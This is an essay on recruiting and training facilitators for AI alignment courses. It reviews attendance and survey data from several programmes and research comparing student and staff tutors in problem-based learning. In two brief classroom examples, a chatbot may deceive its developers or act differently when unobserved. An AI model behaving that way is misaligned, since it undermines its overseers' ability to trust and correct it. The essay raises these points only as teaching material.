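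BlueDot's own assessment of its June 2024 course was more favourable. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) judged that participants picked up knowledge very well, based on interviews, exercises, projects and some facilitators' accounts of the discussions. He rated the course's development of skills, including critical thinking, as only okay, and thought that discussions contributed "somewhat" to critical thinking. He describes these judgements as subjective. If he is right, the readings and exercises may already teach the facts fairly well, and a skilled facilitator could add most by getting participants to reason about them, though reasoning is harder to test than recall.

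Facilitators can also affect how much participants learn between meetings. In 2021 many participants skipped the exercises because facilitators did not ask about them during discussions. Facilitators need no special knowledge of alignment to ask about exercises. In March 2024, BlueDot had participants research different topics and explain them to each other in the session. Participants said this made them feel accountable for the work, although it went badly when a partner had not prepared.

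### Confidence

BlueDot's interviewees did not want to feel stupid when they didn't understand technical material. They were comforted by encouragement from facilitators and by hearing other participants admit that they were struggling. A good icebreaker made them more willing to risk being wrong, because it showed them that others were in a similar position and that little was at stake. A near-peer facilitator may find it easier than an expert to reassure participants, since they can honestly say that the same paper confused them last term.

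More confidence does not always mean more learning. Some interviewees said discussions showed them that they understood the material less well than they had thought, which they found useful and motivating. A facilitator who exposes such a gap might temporarily lower a participant's confidence but improve their understanding by the end of the program.

The evidence on confidence comes mainly from these interviews and the 2021 survey, in which most respondents felt comfortable contributing. The organisers did not ask the same question at the start, so it is unclear how many of them would have been comfortable with any facilitator. One 2021 participant credited the course as a whole with giving them a basic knowledge of most topics on a well-known alignment forum, which stopped them feeling overawed by it.

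### Attendance

Attendance is the easiest outcome to measure, and a facilitator who bores or embarrasses people could plausibly drive them away. The courses below all recorded attendance, though in different ways. AIS Collab Germany describes the two German rounds, which were mostly online and had about 60 active participants each.

| Course | What the organisers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
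| Cambridge course, summer 2021 | Participants who attended at least three quarters of the discussions | About 71% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | Weekly attendance at the start and in week 8 | About 90%, then 40% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | Weekly attendance at the start and end | About 78%, then 48% |
| BlueDot, March 2024 | Participants at the last session before the project phase | 74% |
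| BlueDot, June 2024 | Participants at session 8 | 67% |

The differences may have nothing to do with facilitators. The June course had an extra session, which Jones thought might explain its lower figure. (He also gave the March figure as 71% in his later retrospective.) The gap between Georgia Tech's policy and technical cohorts suggests that the subject may matter too. The organisers at the University of British Columbia were not sure why their retention was fairly strong, but suggested that the free meals helped, since few clubs there offer them. The PhD student who led the programming course attributed its low dropout mostly to luck and thought food was probably the most important thing he had provided.

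BlueDot's experience with projects gives some evidence that personal ties keep participants attending. In March 2024 it rearranged the cohorts before the project phase, and attendance fell from 74% to 54% between one session and the next. One facilitator complained that participants had formed a bond that would have kept them more involved. In June BlueDot kept the cohorts together, and the drop was much smaller. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%. But BlueDot also introduced project templates, published examples and set clearer weekly goals, and Jones was uncertain which changes had helped. Even if keeping the cohorts together was the main cause, participants may have been more loyal to each other than to the facilitator.

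Attendance can also understate what a facilitator contributes. During the March project phase, several participants were recorded as absent because they had arranged one-to-one meetings with their facilitator, which they found more useful than the normal session.

Completion rates depend heavily on whom organisers count. ENAIS, the European network that runs AI Safety Collab, advertised a 63% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 without saying how many people either figure covered. The German round of summer 2024 also had a 63% completion rate, with 38 people finishing out of the 60 who attended at least once, but the rate would have been 46% if the organisers had counted all 82 people they accepted. A group that compares its facilitators by completion rate has to decide whether to count people who never met their facilitator.

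### Career plans

Many groups hope that some participants will go on to work in AI safety, so organisers often ask about careers. In 2021, participants' estimates of their chance of pursuing such a career averaged 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. The organisers asked for both estimates in the final survey because they thought applicants might exaggerate their interest to win a place. This introduces another bias, because people who enjoyed a course may underestimate how interested they were before it.

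The University of British Columbia group surveyed participants anonymously at the first and last sessions of one term's introductory course. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among the 22 people who answered at the first session to 3.69 among the 16 who answered at the last. The median stayed at 3.5.

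Even that small rise could come entirely from people dropping out. If all 16 people who answered at the end had also answered at the start, and none had changed their mind, the other six would need to have averaged about 2.7 at the first session to produce the same figures. People who were less interested in the career may well have been less likely to attend the last session. One of the founders, who also facilitated, did not have the impression that people were changing their plans. The organisers forgot to repeat the survey in the second term.

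In both German rounds, about a quarter of survey respondents reported a long-term interest in an AI safety career. Only about 18 people answered the winter survey and 8 the summer one, so a quarter of the summer responses is two people. Respondents rated their facilitators at about 4.3 out of 5 in winter and 4.1 in summer. AIS Collab Germany treats its results as indicative rather than definitive.

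ARENA runs an intensive programme for people already moving into technical work. It reports that participants' confidence that technical AI safety was right for them rose from 7.9 to 8.4 out of 10 during the programme's fifth round. People who start at 7.9 have largely made up their minds, so the result probably doesn't apply to newcomers in a student group.

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has the most impressive recent career outcomes, with more than 15 members moving into paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the field in 2025–26. The group attributes three of its main successes to one-to-one conversations, including a lunch and a dinner, rather than to its cohorts. It also says that almost everyone who went furthest had expressed an interest in AI safety early on. A facilitator may have helped by noticing these people and introducing them to an organiser, but some of them would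 probably have entered the field anyway.

A change of career plans is a doubtful measure of good teaching. One 2021 participant had been considering work in AI safety for five years and decided during the course that it did not suit them. The facilitator may have served that person very well, although the survey would have recorded the result as a fall. About 5% of respondents also became less worried about AI. They generally felt they had a better understanding of the subject and of how much researchers disagree. Facilitators who let people reach their own conclusions should expect some results like these.

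### Why cohorts are hard to compare

Comparing cohorts may not show what a facilitator contributed, because organisers rarely assign participants at random. The Cambridge organisers put the best-informed participants with the best-informed facilitators, so high scores on a test could have come from the participants' earlier study. BlueDot and the University of British Columbia group considered both experience and availability when forming cohorts. Availability can also affect the comparison, since a cohort that meets at nine in the evening may attract people with full-time jobs and lose them in a busy month.

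Participants also move between facilitators. BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch cohort during its March 2024 course, according to Jones. A participant who learned about interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) from a substitute might still credit or blame their usual facilitator at the end of the course. In June BlueDot disbanded some cohorts that had become too small, so participants who began with an unpopular facilitator could finish with a popular one.

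Participants who drop out are the hardest to learn about. BlueDot sent its March survey to everyone it had accepted, including early dropouts, but did not report how many dropouts replied. When it invited dropouts from the June course to interviews, none responded. Only about half of the 2021 participants completed the final survey. Ratings can favour the worse facilitator when dissatisfied participants leave without giving one. Suppose a facilitator lectures for most of every session, five of the eight participants leave, and the three who enjoy lectures stay and rate the facilitator nine out of ten. A colleague who keeps all eight participants might average only eight out of ten, because some of those who stayed are less enthusiastic.

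Written work could give a better comparison, but BlueDot's records for March were incomplete. Its website lost many exercise answers, and participants who no longer trusted it kept their work elsewhere. The comprehension questions were optional, and in June participants marked their own answers. A student group could get a better comparison with little effort by giving everyone the same short test in the first and last weeks. It could also randomly assign people who can attend either of two cohorts, so that neither facilitator starts with the stronger participants. With only one cohort per facilitator, though, a single talkative participant could still affect the results more than the facilitator does.

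## What do studies of student tutors in other subjects show?

At universities that teach through problem-based learning, researchers have compared the exam results of groups with student tutors and groups with staff tutors, a comparison that alignment groups lack. In problem-based learning, a small group of students discusses a case that they don't yet know enough to explain. In one case from a Dutch health sciences course, a 55-year-old woman lies on the floor with pain that comes in waves and spreads from her lower back to her groin and leg. The students suggest causes, decide what they need to find out, study on their own, then meet again to discuss what they learned. A tutor asks questions, offers information if necessary and keeps everyone involved, but isn't supposed to lecture. Tutoring small groups takes a lot of staff time, so some universities hired older students to do it.

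### Student tutors and staff tutors

One of the largest experiments took place in 1989–90 at the University of Limburg in Maastricht. *Peer versus staff tutoring in problem-based learning* (Schmidt, van der Arend and colleagues, 1995) analysed 98 courses from a four-year health sciences degree, with 1,800 students, 152 staff tutors and 259 student tutors. The university randomly assigned students and tutors to groups for each six-week course, so neither kind of tutor systematically got better students. Tutors had no part in marking their own students.

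The table gives the average exam mark out of 10, with the number of groups in brackets. The pass mark was 6.

| Year of the degree | Student tutor | Staff tutor | Staff advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 (115) | 6.62 (84) | 0.06 |
| 2 | 6.65 (153) | 6.86 (133) | 0.21 |
| 3 | 6.69 (117) | 6.88 (84) | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6.66 (15) | 6.69 (33) | 0.03 |
| All years | 6.64 (400) | 6.79 (334) | 0.15 |

The overall advantage of 0.15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It equals about 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the groups' average marks. Individual students' marks are more spread out, so the advantage would be even smaller if measured in standard deviations of those marks.

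Schmidt and colleagues point out that student-led and staff-led groups did about equally well in the first year. The evidence for a special first-year effect is weak, though such an effect would be encouraging for alignment groups, which mostly teach beginners. The staff advantage did not change significantly from year to year. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true first-year difference somewhere between 0.13 marks in favour of student tutors and 0.25 in favour of staff, a range that includes the overall staff advantage of 0.15.

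First-year students thought student tutors used their knowledge more, made more relevant contributions and asked more stimulating questions than staff did. Students in later years of study rated staff higher on all three. Student tutors also talked with their groups more often than staff did about how well they were working together.

*Facilitating small-group learning* (Moust and Schmidt, 1995) describes two experiments in the university's law faculty, one with 230 first-year students and the other with 160, in which Moust randomly assigned students to staff or student tutors. Neither experiment found a difference in achievement at the end of the course, but experiments of this size can easily miss a small effect. With 230 students, the difference must be about 0.37 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, and detection is harder because students share tutors. The law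 results are therefore compatible with a staff advantage like the one in health sciences.

An earlier study in the same faculty is less encouraging for student tutors. In *Peer teaching and higher level cognitive learning outcomes in problem-based learning* (Moust, De Volder and Nuy, 1989), students with a staff tutor scored significantly higher on a test of higher-order cognitive skills than those with a third- or fourth-year student as tutor. "Higher-order" usually means applying, analysing and judging ideas rather than recalling them. Alignment discussions depend heavily on these skills, so this result may be more relevant than a larger study of ordinary exam marks.

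Studies in other subjects have mostly found no difference in marks between students taught by student tutors and those taught by staff. *Does your group matter?*, a review of research on how these groups work, includes a randomised trial by Kassab and colleagues with 91 third-year medical students in Bahrain. After a one-day workshop on tutoring, students took turns as tutor, with a different one elected each week, so the tutors were no further along in their studies than their groups. The review reports that student tutors bonded better with their groups and faculty tutors did better at discussing the problem, but students learned about the same amount with either. It also covers a larger study by ten Cate and colleagues at Utrecht's medical school, with a sample of 9,923, which found no significant difference in course grades between students with near-peer tutors and those with staff tutors.

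Equal marks might mean that student tutors are as good as staff, or that exams are a poor measure of tutors. In *Comparison of tutored group with tutorless group in problem-based mixed learning sessions* (Hayashi, Tsunekawa and colleagues, 2013), first-year medical students in Japan worked in a group with a tutor in one session and without a tutor in another, and their average written exam scores did not differ significantly. Students who must pass an exam can learn the material from books and from each other, and may study harder if their tutor is poor. Someone who takes an alignment course voluntarily has less reason to do so.

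### Subject experts and non-experts

Staff differ from students in age, status and teaching experience as well as in knowledge, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of knowing the subject. *Influence of tutors' subject-matter expertise on student effort and achievement* (Schmidt, van der Arend and colleagues, 1993) instead compared staff tutors with each other, using 336 groups from the Limburg health sciences programme. Students whose tutor was an expert in the topic spent more time studying on their own and achieved somewhat better results. The effect on achievement was strongest in the first year. Skill in guiding the discussion also mattered, and tutors who used their knowledge more tended to be better at it.

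Beginners at the same university benefited most from an expert but did about as well with a student tutor as with staff. One possible explanation is that student tutors know the topic better than non-expert staff do. An older student on the same degree has probably studied it for an exam, while a lecturer from another specialism may never have studied it. If so, a group that can't find an alignment researcher might do better to ask someone who completed the group's programme last term than a philosophy lecturer who leads excellent seminars but has read nothing about AI.

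In *Resolving inconsistencies in tutor expertise research*, Schmidt (1994) analysed expert staff, non-expert staff and student tutors together, using 4,111 records from the same year. The tutor's expertise mattered mainly when a course was poorly structured or when students reported that they lacked prior knowledge. Schmidt's explanation is that students need either prior knowledge or a well-designed course to show them what is relevant, and those who have neither turn to the tutor.

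Schmidt's finding that expertise helped when students were new to a subject and the course had little structure is probably the most useful one for alignment groups. Many of their participants are new to the subject, and the course may be little more than a list of papers in which the same words mean different things. An organiser who can't recruit an expert can still improve the structure, for example by telling participants which two claims in a paper to concentrate on.

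Expertise can also make a tutor worse. McMaster University in Canada, where problem-based learning began, originally favoured tutors who did not know the subject, because it worried that expert faculty might slip back into lecturing. *Influence of Tutor Behaviours on the Process of Problem-Based Learning* (Chng, 2013) reviews later studies, which only partly support this worry. Silver and Wilkerson found that expert tutors directed the group more, answered more questions directly and contributed more to the discussion. Davis and colleagues found no such differences in behaviour, but the experts' students did better. Dolmans and colleagues found no effect of expertise on achievement.

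Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, provide only limited evidence on whether tutors' expertise matters. *Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning* (Leary, Walker and colleagues, 2013) combined 223 results from 94 studies. Students in problem-based courses did better than those in conventional courses by about 0.24 standard deviations, and the size of this advantage was unrelated to whether their tutors were experts. Students learned less as their tutors' experience increased. However, the original studies compared problem-based courses with conventional ones, rather than expert tutors with non-experts, so courses with expert tutors might also have had harder exams or different students.

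An earlier analysis, *Expert Versus Novice Tutors*, found that courses with both peer tutors and instructors did better than courses with only one or the other. This gives some support to pairing a recent graduate with a researcher, but the finding also relies on comparisons between different courses.

A more recent meta-analysis, *The Impact of Tutor Expertise on the Students' Scores in Active Learning* (Mlika, Zorgati and Mezni, 2022), combined studies of 3,169 students and calculated an advantage of 0.84 points for students with non-expert tutors. This number is hard to interpret because the definition of "expert" changed from study to study. In one, it meant tutors who marked leniently, and in another, tutors who got on well with students. By the reviewers' count, five comparisons favoured experts, one favoured non-experts and eight found no significant difference. They estimated that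 98% of the variation in results came from differences between the studies rather than chance, but the statistical model they describe assumes that all the studies measured the same effect.

Zha, Estes and Xu combined 28 studies of peer-led learning in higher education, from six countries and published between 1993 and 2017. Students in peer-led learning achieved moderately more than students in other arrangements, and peer leaders did best with problem-based tasks. This is a reason to expect student-led discussion can work well outside medicine and law. It doesn't show that a student leads a discussion better than an expert would, because part of the benefit may come from having a discussion at all.

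### Schmidt and Moust's model

Henk Schmidt and Jos Moust proposed a model of effective tutoring that could explain how student tutors make up for knowing less. It has three main ingredients. One is subject expertise. Another is social congruence, which means being at ease with students and interested in their lives and studies. The third is cognitive congruence, which is a tutor's ability to explain in terms that learners can follow and to see where they are confused. As Chng and Loda, Erschens and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and social congruence in peer-assisted learning*, describe it, the model works roughly as follows:

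1. Subject expertise and social congruence both contribute to cognitive congruence. To clear up a confusion, a tutor has to understand the topic and also know how the students are thinking about it.
2. Cognitive congruence helps the group to function well. Social congruence also does this directly, because people speak more freely with a tutor they find approachable.
3. Members of a group that functions well spend more time studying on their own.
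4. The extra study improves their achievement.

Subject expertise also has a small direct effect on achievement.

In an alignment cohort, this might begin when a participant says that a chatbot trained to be helpful must want to help. The facilitator made the same assumption a term ago, so they recognise it and mention a pupil who works hard only while the teacher is watching. Two other participants start arguing about whether anyone could tell the difference from the outside, and one of them goes home and reads the optional paper. The facilitator needed to remember being confused and to have got past it. In this model, a facilitator who is close to the participants still needs to understand the subject.

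Moust and Schmidt found some of the expected differences when they asked first-year law students in two courses to rate their tutors on five-point scales. For cognitive congruence, student tutors averaged 3.7 in the first course and 3.6 in the second, while staff averaged 3.4 and 3.3. The gap was wider for understanding and taking an interest in students' lives, where student tutors averaged 3.0 and 3.1 and staff 2.6 and 2.5. Students also found staff more authoritarian, and one said in an interview that students could talk to a student tutor "more freely". But the first course had only 13 tutors and the second only 9, and the analysis treated each student's rating as independent. A few unusually friendly student tutors could have produced much of the difference.

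Other studies have not found that student tutors are closer to their groups. In *Near-peer teaching in problem-based learning*, 136 students with staff tutors rated them an average of 4.23 out of 5 for cognitive congruence and 4.26 for social congruence. The 76 students with near-peer tutors gave them 4.20 and 4.16, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Effect of problem-based learning tutor seniority on medical students' emotions*, a Japanese study, compared fourth-year students tutored by sixth-years with those tutored by faculty and found no significant difference in the fourth-years' emotions during the session. Being young is therefore unlikely to be enough for a facilitator to put a cohort at ease.

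Loda and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which students rated their tutors' congruence. The weighted averages were 3.84 out of 5 for cognitive congruence and 3.95 for social congruence, so students generally rated their tutors well on both. Loda and colleagues set out to exclude staff tutors, so these averages don't show that student tutors were better than staff. They also don't show that congruence improved learning.

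Evidence for the links between the model's parts is mostly correlational. In two studies from Singapore that Loda and colleagues include, tutors with higher social congruence also had higher cognitive congruence, as the model predicts. The path coefficients were 0.28 and 0.51. A coefficient of 0.5 means that tutors one standard deviation higher on social congruence were about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive congruence. However, the same students rated both qualities in the same questionnaire, so students who liked a tutor may have given high marks for both.

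In the original model, cognitive congruence links a tutor's other qualities to what students learn. But in a later test, *Effects of tutor-related behaviours on the process of problem-based learning*, Chng, Yew and Schmidt (2011) found that social congruence had more influence than subject expertise or cognitive congruence at every phase of learning. Studies by Chng and colleagues in the Loda review had only 7 and 11 tutors, too few to separate the effects of qualities that often occur together.

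It isn't clear that students distinguish social from cognitive congruence. *A novel instrument of cognitive and social congruence within peer-assisted learning* used factor analysis, which finds questionnaire items that people tend to answer alike. Informal communication and a non-judgemental atmosphere, which earlier researchers had counted as social, were grouped with cognitive congruence. Explaining topics in students' own language was grouped with social congruence. In interviews reported in *Qualitative analysis of cognitive and social congruence in peer-assisted learning*, trust in the tutor came up under both headings. Students may simply be reporting that they get on with a tutor and understand what the tutor says. The research gives facilitators a good reason to be approachable, but it only weakly supports the sequence of causes that Schmidt and Moust proposed.

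### What experts overlook and what tutors learn

Experts may misjudge what beginners find hard because they no longer notice all the steps in their own reasoning. Moust and Schmidt quote Cornwall, who introduced the term "cognitive congruence". Cornwall argued that a peer's explanation is almost bound to be at the learner's level, because the peer will very probably refer only to concepts and facts the learner already knows. An expert has to make an effort to see the subject as the learner does, and even the best teachers don't always manage this.

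Chng describes a Limburg study in which faculty tutors made more use of their knowledge, while student tutors were better at identifying with students' difficulties. In an alignment group, for example, an alignment researcher might say that a model "generalised badly out of distribution", meaning that it behaved badly in situations unlike those in its training, without noticing that half the cohort doesn't understand the term. A recent participant is more likely to remember looking it up.

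Most of this evidence is about whether students feel understood, not whether tutors can predict their mistakes. An alignment group could easily test the latter by asking a researcher and a near-peer facilitator, before a short quiz, to guess which questions most of the cohort would get wrong, then checking who guessed better.

Near-peers also can't correct a mistake that they share with the participants, and they may be less sure how to handle a question that has no settled answer. *Comparison of Practical Skills Teaching by Near-Peers and Faculty*, a study of participants' views in a medical curriculum in Bern, found that near-peers created a learning climate that participants thought helpful. But participants also valued the way faculty got students to think about open questions. The Bern students were learning practical clinical skills, where such questions presumably come up less often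 than in an alignment discussion.

A student who leads a cohort may also learn from doing so. Moust and Schmidt cite research by Webb which suggests that members of a discussion group benefit from helping each other, because explaining something extends their knowledge and makes it easier to remember. A facilitator who has to explain reward models will probably find out while preparing that they don't fully understand them.

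However, the benefit seems to come from explaining, and a good facilitator leaves much of the explaining to participants. If facilitators take over the explanations to learn more themselves, the eight participants lose that chance to learn. What facilitators learn is a better reason to keep them for a second term, when a new cohort can benefit from it.

### Do the findings apply to alignment discussions?

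The student tutors in these studies usually had advantages that a campus facilitator lacks. Their universities set a syllabus, wrote the cases and exams, and employed staff who could answer questions. Most of the questions had accepted answers. The tutors were also often well ahead of their students. In the Limburg law courses, third- and fourth-year students taught first-years after the same preparation as staff. A campus facilitator may have started the subject six months before the participants.

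The finding that student and staff tutors produce similar marks probably depends on these advantages. When a course has an exam, everyone can work out what they need to learn, and student tutors make use of this. The law students in Moust and Schmidt's study reported that student tutors referred to the exam more often than staff did, for example by mentioning topics the students would certainly have to know. Students can also use textbooks and exams to catch a tutor's mistakes. If a law tutor explains a rule wrongly, some students will notice when they read the chapter. If an alignment facilitator confuses inner and outer alignment, participants may have only a difficult paper to check against, and they won't take an exam that could reveal the misunderstanding.

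Findings about how people behave in a small group are more likely to apply. Students in any subject can be reluctant to look foolish in front of someone important, and a specialist can easily talk too much. BlueDot's interviewees did not want to feel stupid, which is much the same concern that the Dutch law students described. Social congruence may matter more in an alignment group than in a degree course, because a medical student with an unfriendly tutor still has to turn up and pass, while an alignment participant can stop coming.

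Schmidt's finding about structure and prior knowledge probably applies to alignment too, and it makes the case for expertise stronger there than in most of the courses researchers have studied. The strength of that case will vary within a cohort. A doctoral student in machine learning may need little help with a paper on training methods, because they already have a framework for it, but may have no framework for a week on international agreements.

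Expertise also means something slightly different in alignment, where few questions are settled. An expert anatomy tutor can say which explanation is correct, while an alignment researcher often can't, but may know which arguments other researchers have already answered and what they actually disagree about. No study described here measured the value of that kind of knowledge.

The best argument for a facilitator one cohort ahead starts with the Limburg experiment, where professional teachers knew far more than student tutors but raised average marks by only 0.15 out of 10. If that gap in knowledge matters so little, the gap between a good near-peer and a slightly better-informed one may hardly matter. A near-peer has also struggled recently with the same readings. An organiser can supply some of the missing structure in a session plan and find a researcher to answer the remaining questions.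 If nobody else is available, the alternative is no cohort, which none of these experiments considered.

Nobody has tested such a facilitator in conditions like those of an alignment course, which is the best argument against using one. The reassuring results come from courses with exams and accepted answers, and mostly from tutors who were years ahead of their students. Alignment courses often combine loose structure with inexperienced participants, and Schmidt found that expertise mattered most in those conditions. Results from the law study that tested higher-order skills also favoured staff.

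Mistakes can also pass from one cohort to the next when each term's graduates teach the following term. Suppose that 20% of participants finish the course with a particular misunderstanding if their facilitator doesn't share it, and 60% do if the facilitator does. These numbers are invented for illustration. If *p* is the share of facilitators with the misunderstanding, the share of their participants who finish with it is

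0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

If the group picks its next facilitators at random from these graduates, *p* changes each term until the two shares are equal, at *p* = 1/3. About a third of cohorts would then have a facilitator who confidently taught the mistake. A group whose facilitators always understood the point would stay at 20%. The difference is moderate, and checking new facilitators' understanding before they start could reduce it.

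## How are facilitators trained, and does the training work?

Programmes that train new facilitators spend between one and about eight hours on it, mostly teaching them how to run a discussion. They rarely check whether a facilitator understands the course's main ideas. That may not matter if a programme recruits people who already know the subject, but many student groups recruit last term's participants.

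### The EA Virtual Programs training

The fullest public account of facilitator training is McCurdy's *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide*, which comes from outside AI alignment. It describes the training she put together for about 100 facilitators at EA Virtual Programs, which offers online courses on effective altruism in the small-group format that EA Cambridge adapted for alignment. A shortage of skilled moderators had held back large discussion programmes, and she hoped that training would bring new facilitators up to standard quickly.

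McCurdy thought that facilitators could read some advice for themselves but needed to practise other things with people, such as stepping into a discussion quickly and tactfully. She surveyed experienced facilitators, put their advice in a document and sent it to everyone. She then ran a mandatory session on Zoom. About half of it was a presentation, and the other half was a role-playing exercise in small breakout rooms, which worked as follows:

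1. The trainer gives each room a script for a mock discussion.
2. One trainee moderates, while the others act as types of people who sometimes turn up in discussions, such as someone who keeps interrupting.
3. After four minutes the discussion stops, and the room spends four minutes talking about how the moderator handled it.
4. Another trainee takes over as moderator.

The exercise originally had five minutes of discussion and three of feedback. Four trainees said the feedback was too short, and nobody complained after McCurdy changed the timing. Each turn takes eight minutes, so a group of five needs 40 minutes for everyone to moderate once. Each person moderates for only four minutes, which means much of what they learn has to come from playing a part in other people's turns and discussing them afterwards.

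Of the 82 trainees who said which part of the session was most valuable, 80 named the role-play and the feedback discussions, and the other two named the part of the presentation about common pitfalls. When McCurdy asked how to improve the training, the most common request was for more time on role-play, which 10 of the 70 who answered made. Of the 56 who said which part was least valuable, 13 named a talk on effective altruism and other movements, and 7 complained that the presentation was obvious, not interactive or a repeat of the document. But four people asked for a write-up much like the document they had already received, which suggests that they hadn't read it. McCurdy decided to shorten the presentation but keep the repetition.

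Four trainees wanted more help with the scripts, such as explanations of jargon or sample lines, because they found the topics hard to improvise about. Alignment would probably be harder still, since few people can improvise a plausible four-minute disagreement about reward models.

Trainees could also attend two optional sessions. In one, they practised answering common criticisms and misconceptions. In the other, they watched four two-minute videos of facilitators handling familiar situations, and took turns moderating a discussion of what had gone well or badly. Few trainees gave feedback on the videos, and two of the four who suggested improvements wanted better acting or more realistic discussions. McCurdy had considered using clips of real conversations but wanted to share the videos publicly without invading anyone's privacy. A student group that only wants to train its own facilitators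 could record a session with the cohort's permission and delete the recording afterwards.

An alignment group can easily write its own characters. One trainee might play a computer science student who answers every question first, another might speak only when asked, and a third might keep bringing the discussion back to consciousness. A character can also test the moderator's knowledge of the material by confidently making a false claim, such as that a reward model is the chatbot people talk to. The moderator has to notice the mistake and decide whether to correct it or ask the others what they think. Someone who knows the subject needs to lead the feedback on that scene, because near-peers may agree with the mistake.

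Even with better scripts, trainees in a role-play may be unable to imitate someone hearing the course's ideas for the first time, because they have all taken it themselves. They can interrupt or sulk convincingly, but real participants will be confused in ways that nobody at the training thought of.

### Training for alignment courses

EA Cambridge offered the facilitators of its summer 2021 course a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and role-played leading a difficult discussion. If the role-play took half the hour and each turn lasted eight minutes, only three people in each room could have practiced leading.

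BlueDot's training became longer. Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics with extensive teaching and facilitation experience, helped BlueDot redesign it in early 2023. Their write-up, *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, describes that version as two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with an hour or two of reading and written exercises. The terms for AI Safety Fundamentals that were still online in October 2025 set out two weeks of training, each with two hours of independent study and a two-hour discussion led by BlueDot staff. BlueDot said that this training covered facilitation skills rather than knowledge of AI safety.

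The Center for AI Safety asks for much less time. Facilitators of its AI Safety, Ethics and Society course attend a one-hour session the week before the course starts and receive examples of how to run each meeting. ENAIS offered facilitator training to the local groups that joined AI Safety Collab in 2025, but its announcement did not include the training's length or content.

| Training | Live sessions | Preparation |
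|---|---|---|
| EA Virtual Programs | One mandatory session and two optional ones | A document of advice |
| EA Cambridge, summer 2021 | One optional hour | None mentioned |
| BlueDot, early 2023 | Two sessions of 90 minutes | 1 to 2 hours |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online in October 2025 | Two sessions of 2 hours | 2 hours a week for two weeks |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, November 2025 | One hour | None mentioned |
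| Saeri and Noetel, 2023 | Two workshops of 2 hours | 1 to 2 hours a week for two weeks |

The last row is a course that Saeri and Noetel adapted from their work for BlueDot and taught to organisers and staff of effective altruism groups in Australia and New Zealand. Their account is detailed enough for another group to copy the course. Before each workshop, participants spent an hour or two on videos, book chapters and written reflection. In one exercise, they chose two items from a long list of guidelines for facilitators and described how they would apply each at a future event.

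Participants spent most of the workshop practicing. In one activity, a participant led a discussion, for perhaps 15 minutes, about how facilitators commonly fail and what values would help them do better. The group worked on a shared online whiteboard. Everyone then spent a few minutes writing feedback, with the leader writing about their own performance. In another activity, which lasted 40 minutes, one participant led the group in critiquing an existing learning exercise for 15 minutes, and another then led the group in redesigning it.

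These 15-minute turns are almost four times as long as those in the EA Virtual Programs training, so a discussion has time to stall and the facilitator has time to revive it. But fewer people get to practise. With five minutes for feedback after each turn, a two-hour workshop has room for at most six turns.

The course also taught a simple cycle for leading a discussion, called APPLES and adapted from *Mastering Facilitation* (2020). The facilitator asks a question, pauses, picks a person, listens, elaborates on the answer, and summarises. In an alignment cohort, a facilitator might ask what evidence would show that a chatbot was deceiving its developers, wait ten seconds, and invite a quiet member to begin. She suggests checking whether the chatbot's answers change when nobody appears to be watching. The facilitator listens, adds that researchers have tried something similar and describes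 one difficulty they had, then summarises the suggestions so far and asks the next question. Saeri and Noetel made the cycle less strict than the original and encouraged facilitators to keep asking themselves what the group was trying to achieve at that moment.

Anyone can learn to pause for ten seconds. Elaborating is harder for a near-peer facilitator, who may not know what researchers have tried.

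### Using BlueDot's materials on campus

BlueDot Impact lets other groups use the readings, exercises and session plans from its facilitator training, but says it can't run the training for them. One unit, *Facilitating Sessions*, sets 45 minutes of material, including a facilitator's handbook and a guide to questioning techniques. Optional readings cover challenging behaviour and the difference between an instructor and a facilitator. A student can work through all of this alone with a free account. But BlueDot's *Facilitator Training* promises practical skills as well as theory, and the student needs other people to practise those skills with.

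The group therefore has to find somebody to lead the practice. Some of Saeri and Noetel's participants said the most valuable thing about the course was that the leaders made it safe to fail, hear criticism and try again. Saeri and Noetel concluded that the training may be hard to scale because the leaders, participants and setting all need careful selection. If they are right, a group that downloads the session plans but has nobody suitable to lead the sessions will benefit much less than BlueDot's facilitators did.

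Last term's facilitators are the obvious people to ask for help with training, since they remember what went wrong. Staff at a university's teaching centre might also help, and they wouldn't need to know anything about alignment to coach someone in asking questions.

Small groups also have too few trainees to stage a practice discussion. A group with two new facilitators would need organisers or former participants to play the other parts. Several groups could train together online, which is one attraction of a shared programme like AI Safety Collab.

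Eight hours of training is also a lot to ask of a volunteer. A facilitator on the 2021 course worked about that much in two ordinary weeks. A group could fit the most popular part of the training into a two-hour evening session. Six people could each take two turns as moderator, with four minutes of discussion and four of feedback per turn. This would take 96 minutes, leaving 24 for an introduction and a break. A second turn lets people use the feedback from their first, which the original eight-minute format doesn't guarantee.

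### Content knowledge

Saeri and Noetel write that when BlueDot commissioned its 2023 training, its facilitators were experts in the content who needed some skill in teaching and leading groups. It therefore made sense to train them only in facilitation. BlueDot also expected each facilitator to spend two hours a week refreshing their knowledge of the curriculum, which is enough for someone who has worked in the field and forgotten the details. The Center for AI Safety can keep its training to an hour partly because it requires facilitators to have significant previous engagement with AI safety.

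A student group that copies the training but not the entry requirements will have facilitators who lack some of the knowledge the training assumes. Groups that can't require research experience, as MIT AI Alignment does, have to teach facilitators some of the content.

Student tutors in established subjects worry about content too. In *Enhancing peer teaching and psychological outcomes in medical education*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked final-year medical students in China to keep journals while they taught first-years. One of four recurring themes was uncertainty about whether their content was accurate. The others were communication barriers, managing discussions and low confidence early on. These tutors were close to qualifying as doctors, so a campus facilitator who isn't worried about accuracy after one eight-week course may not know what they have missed.

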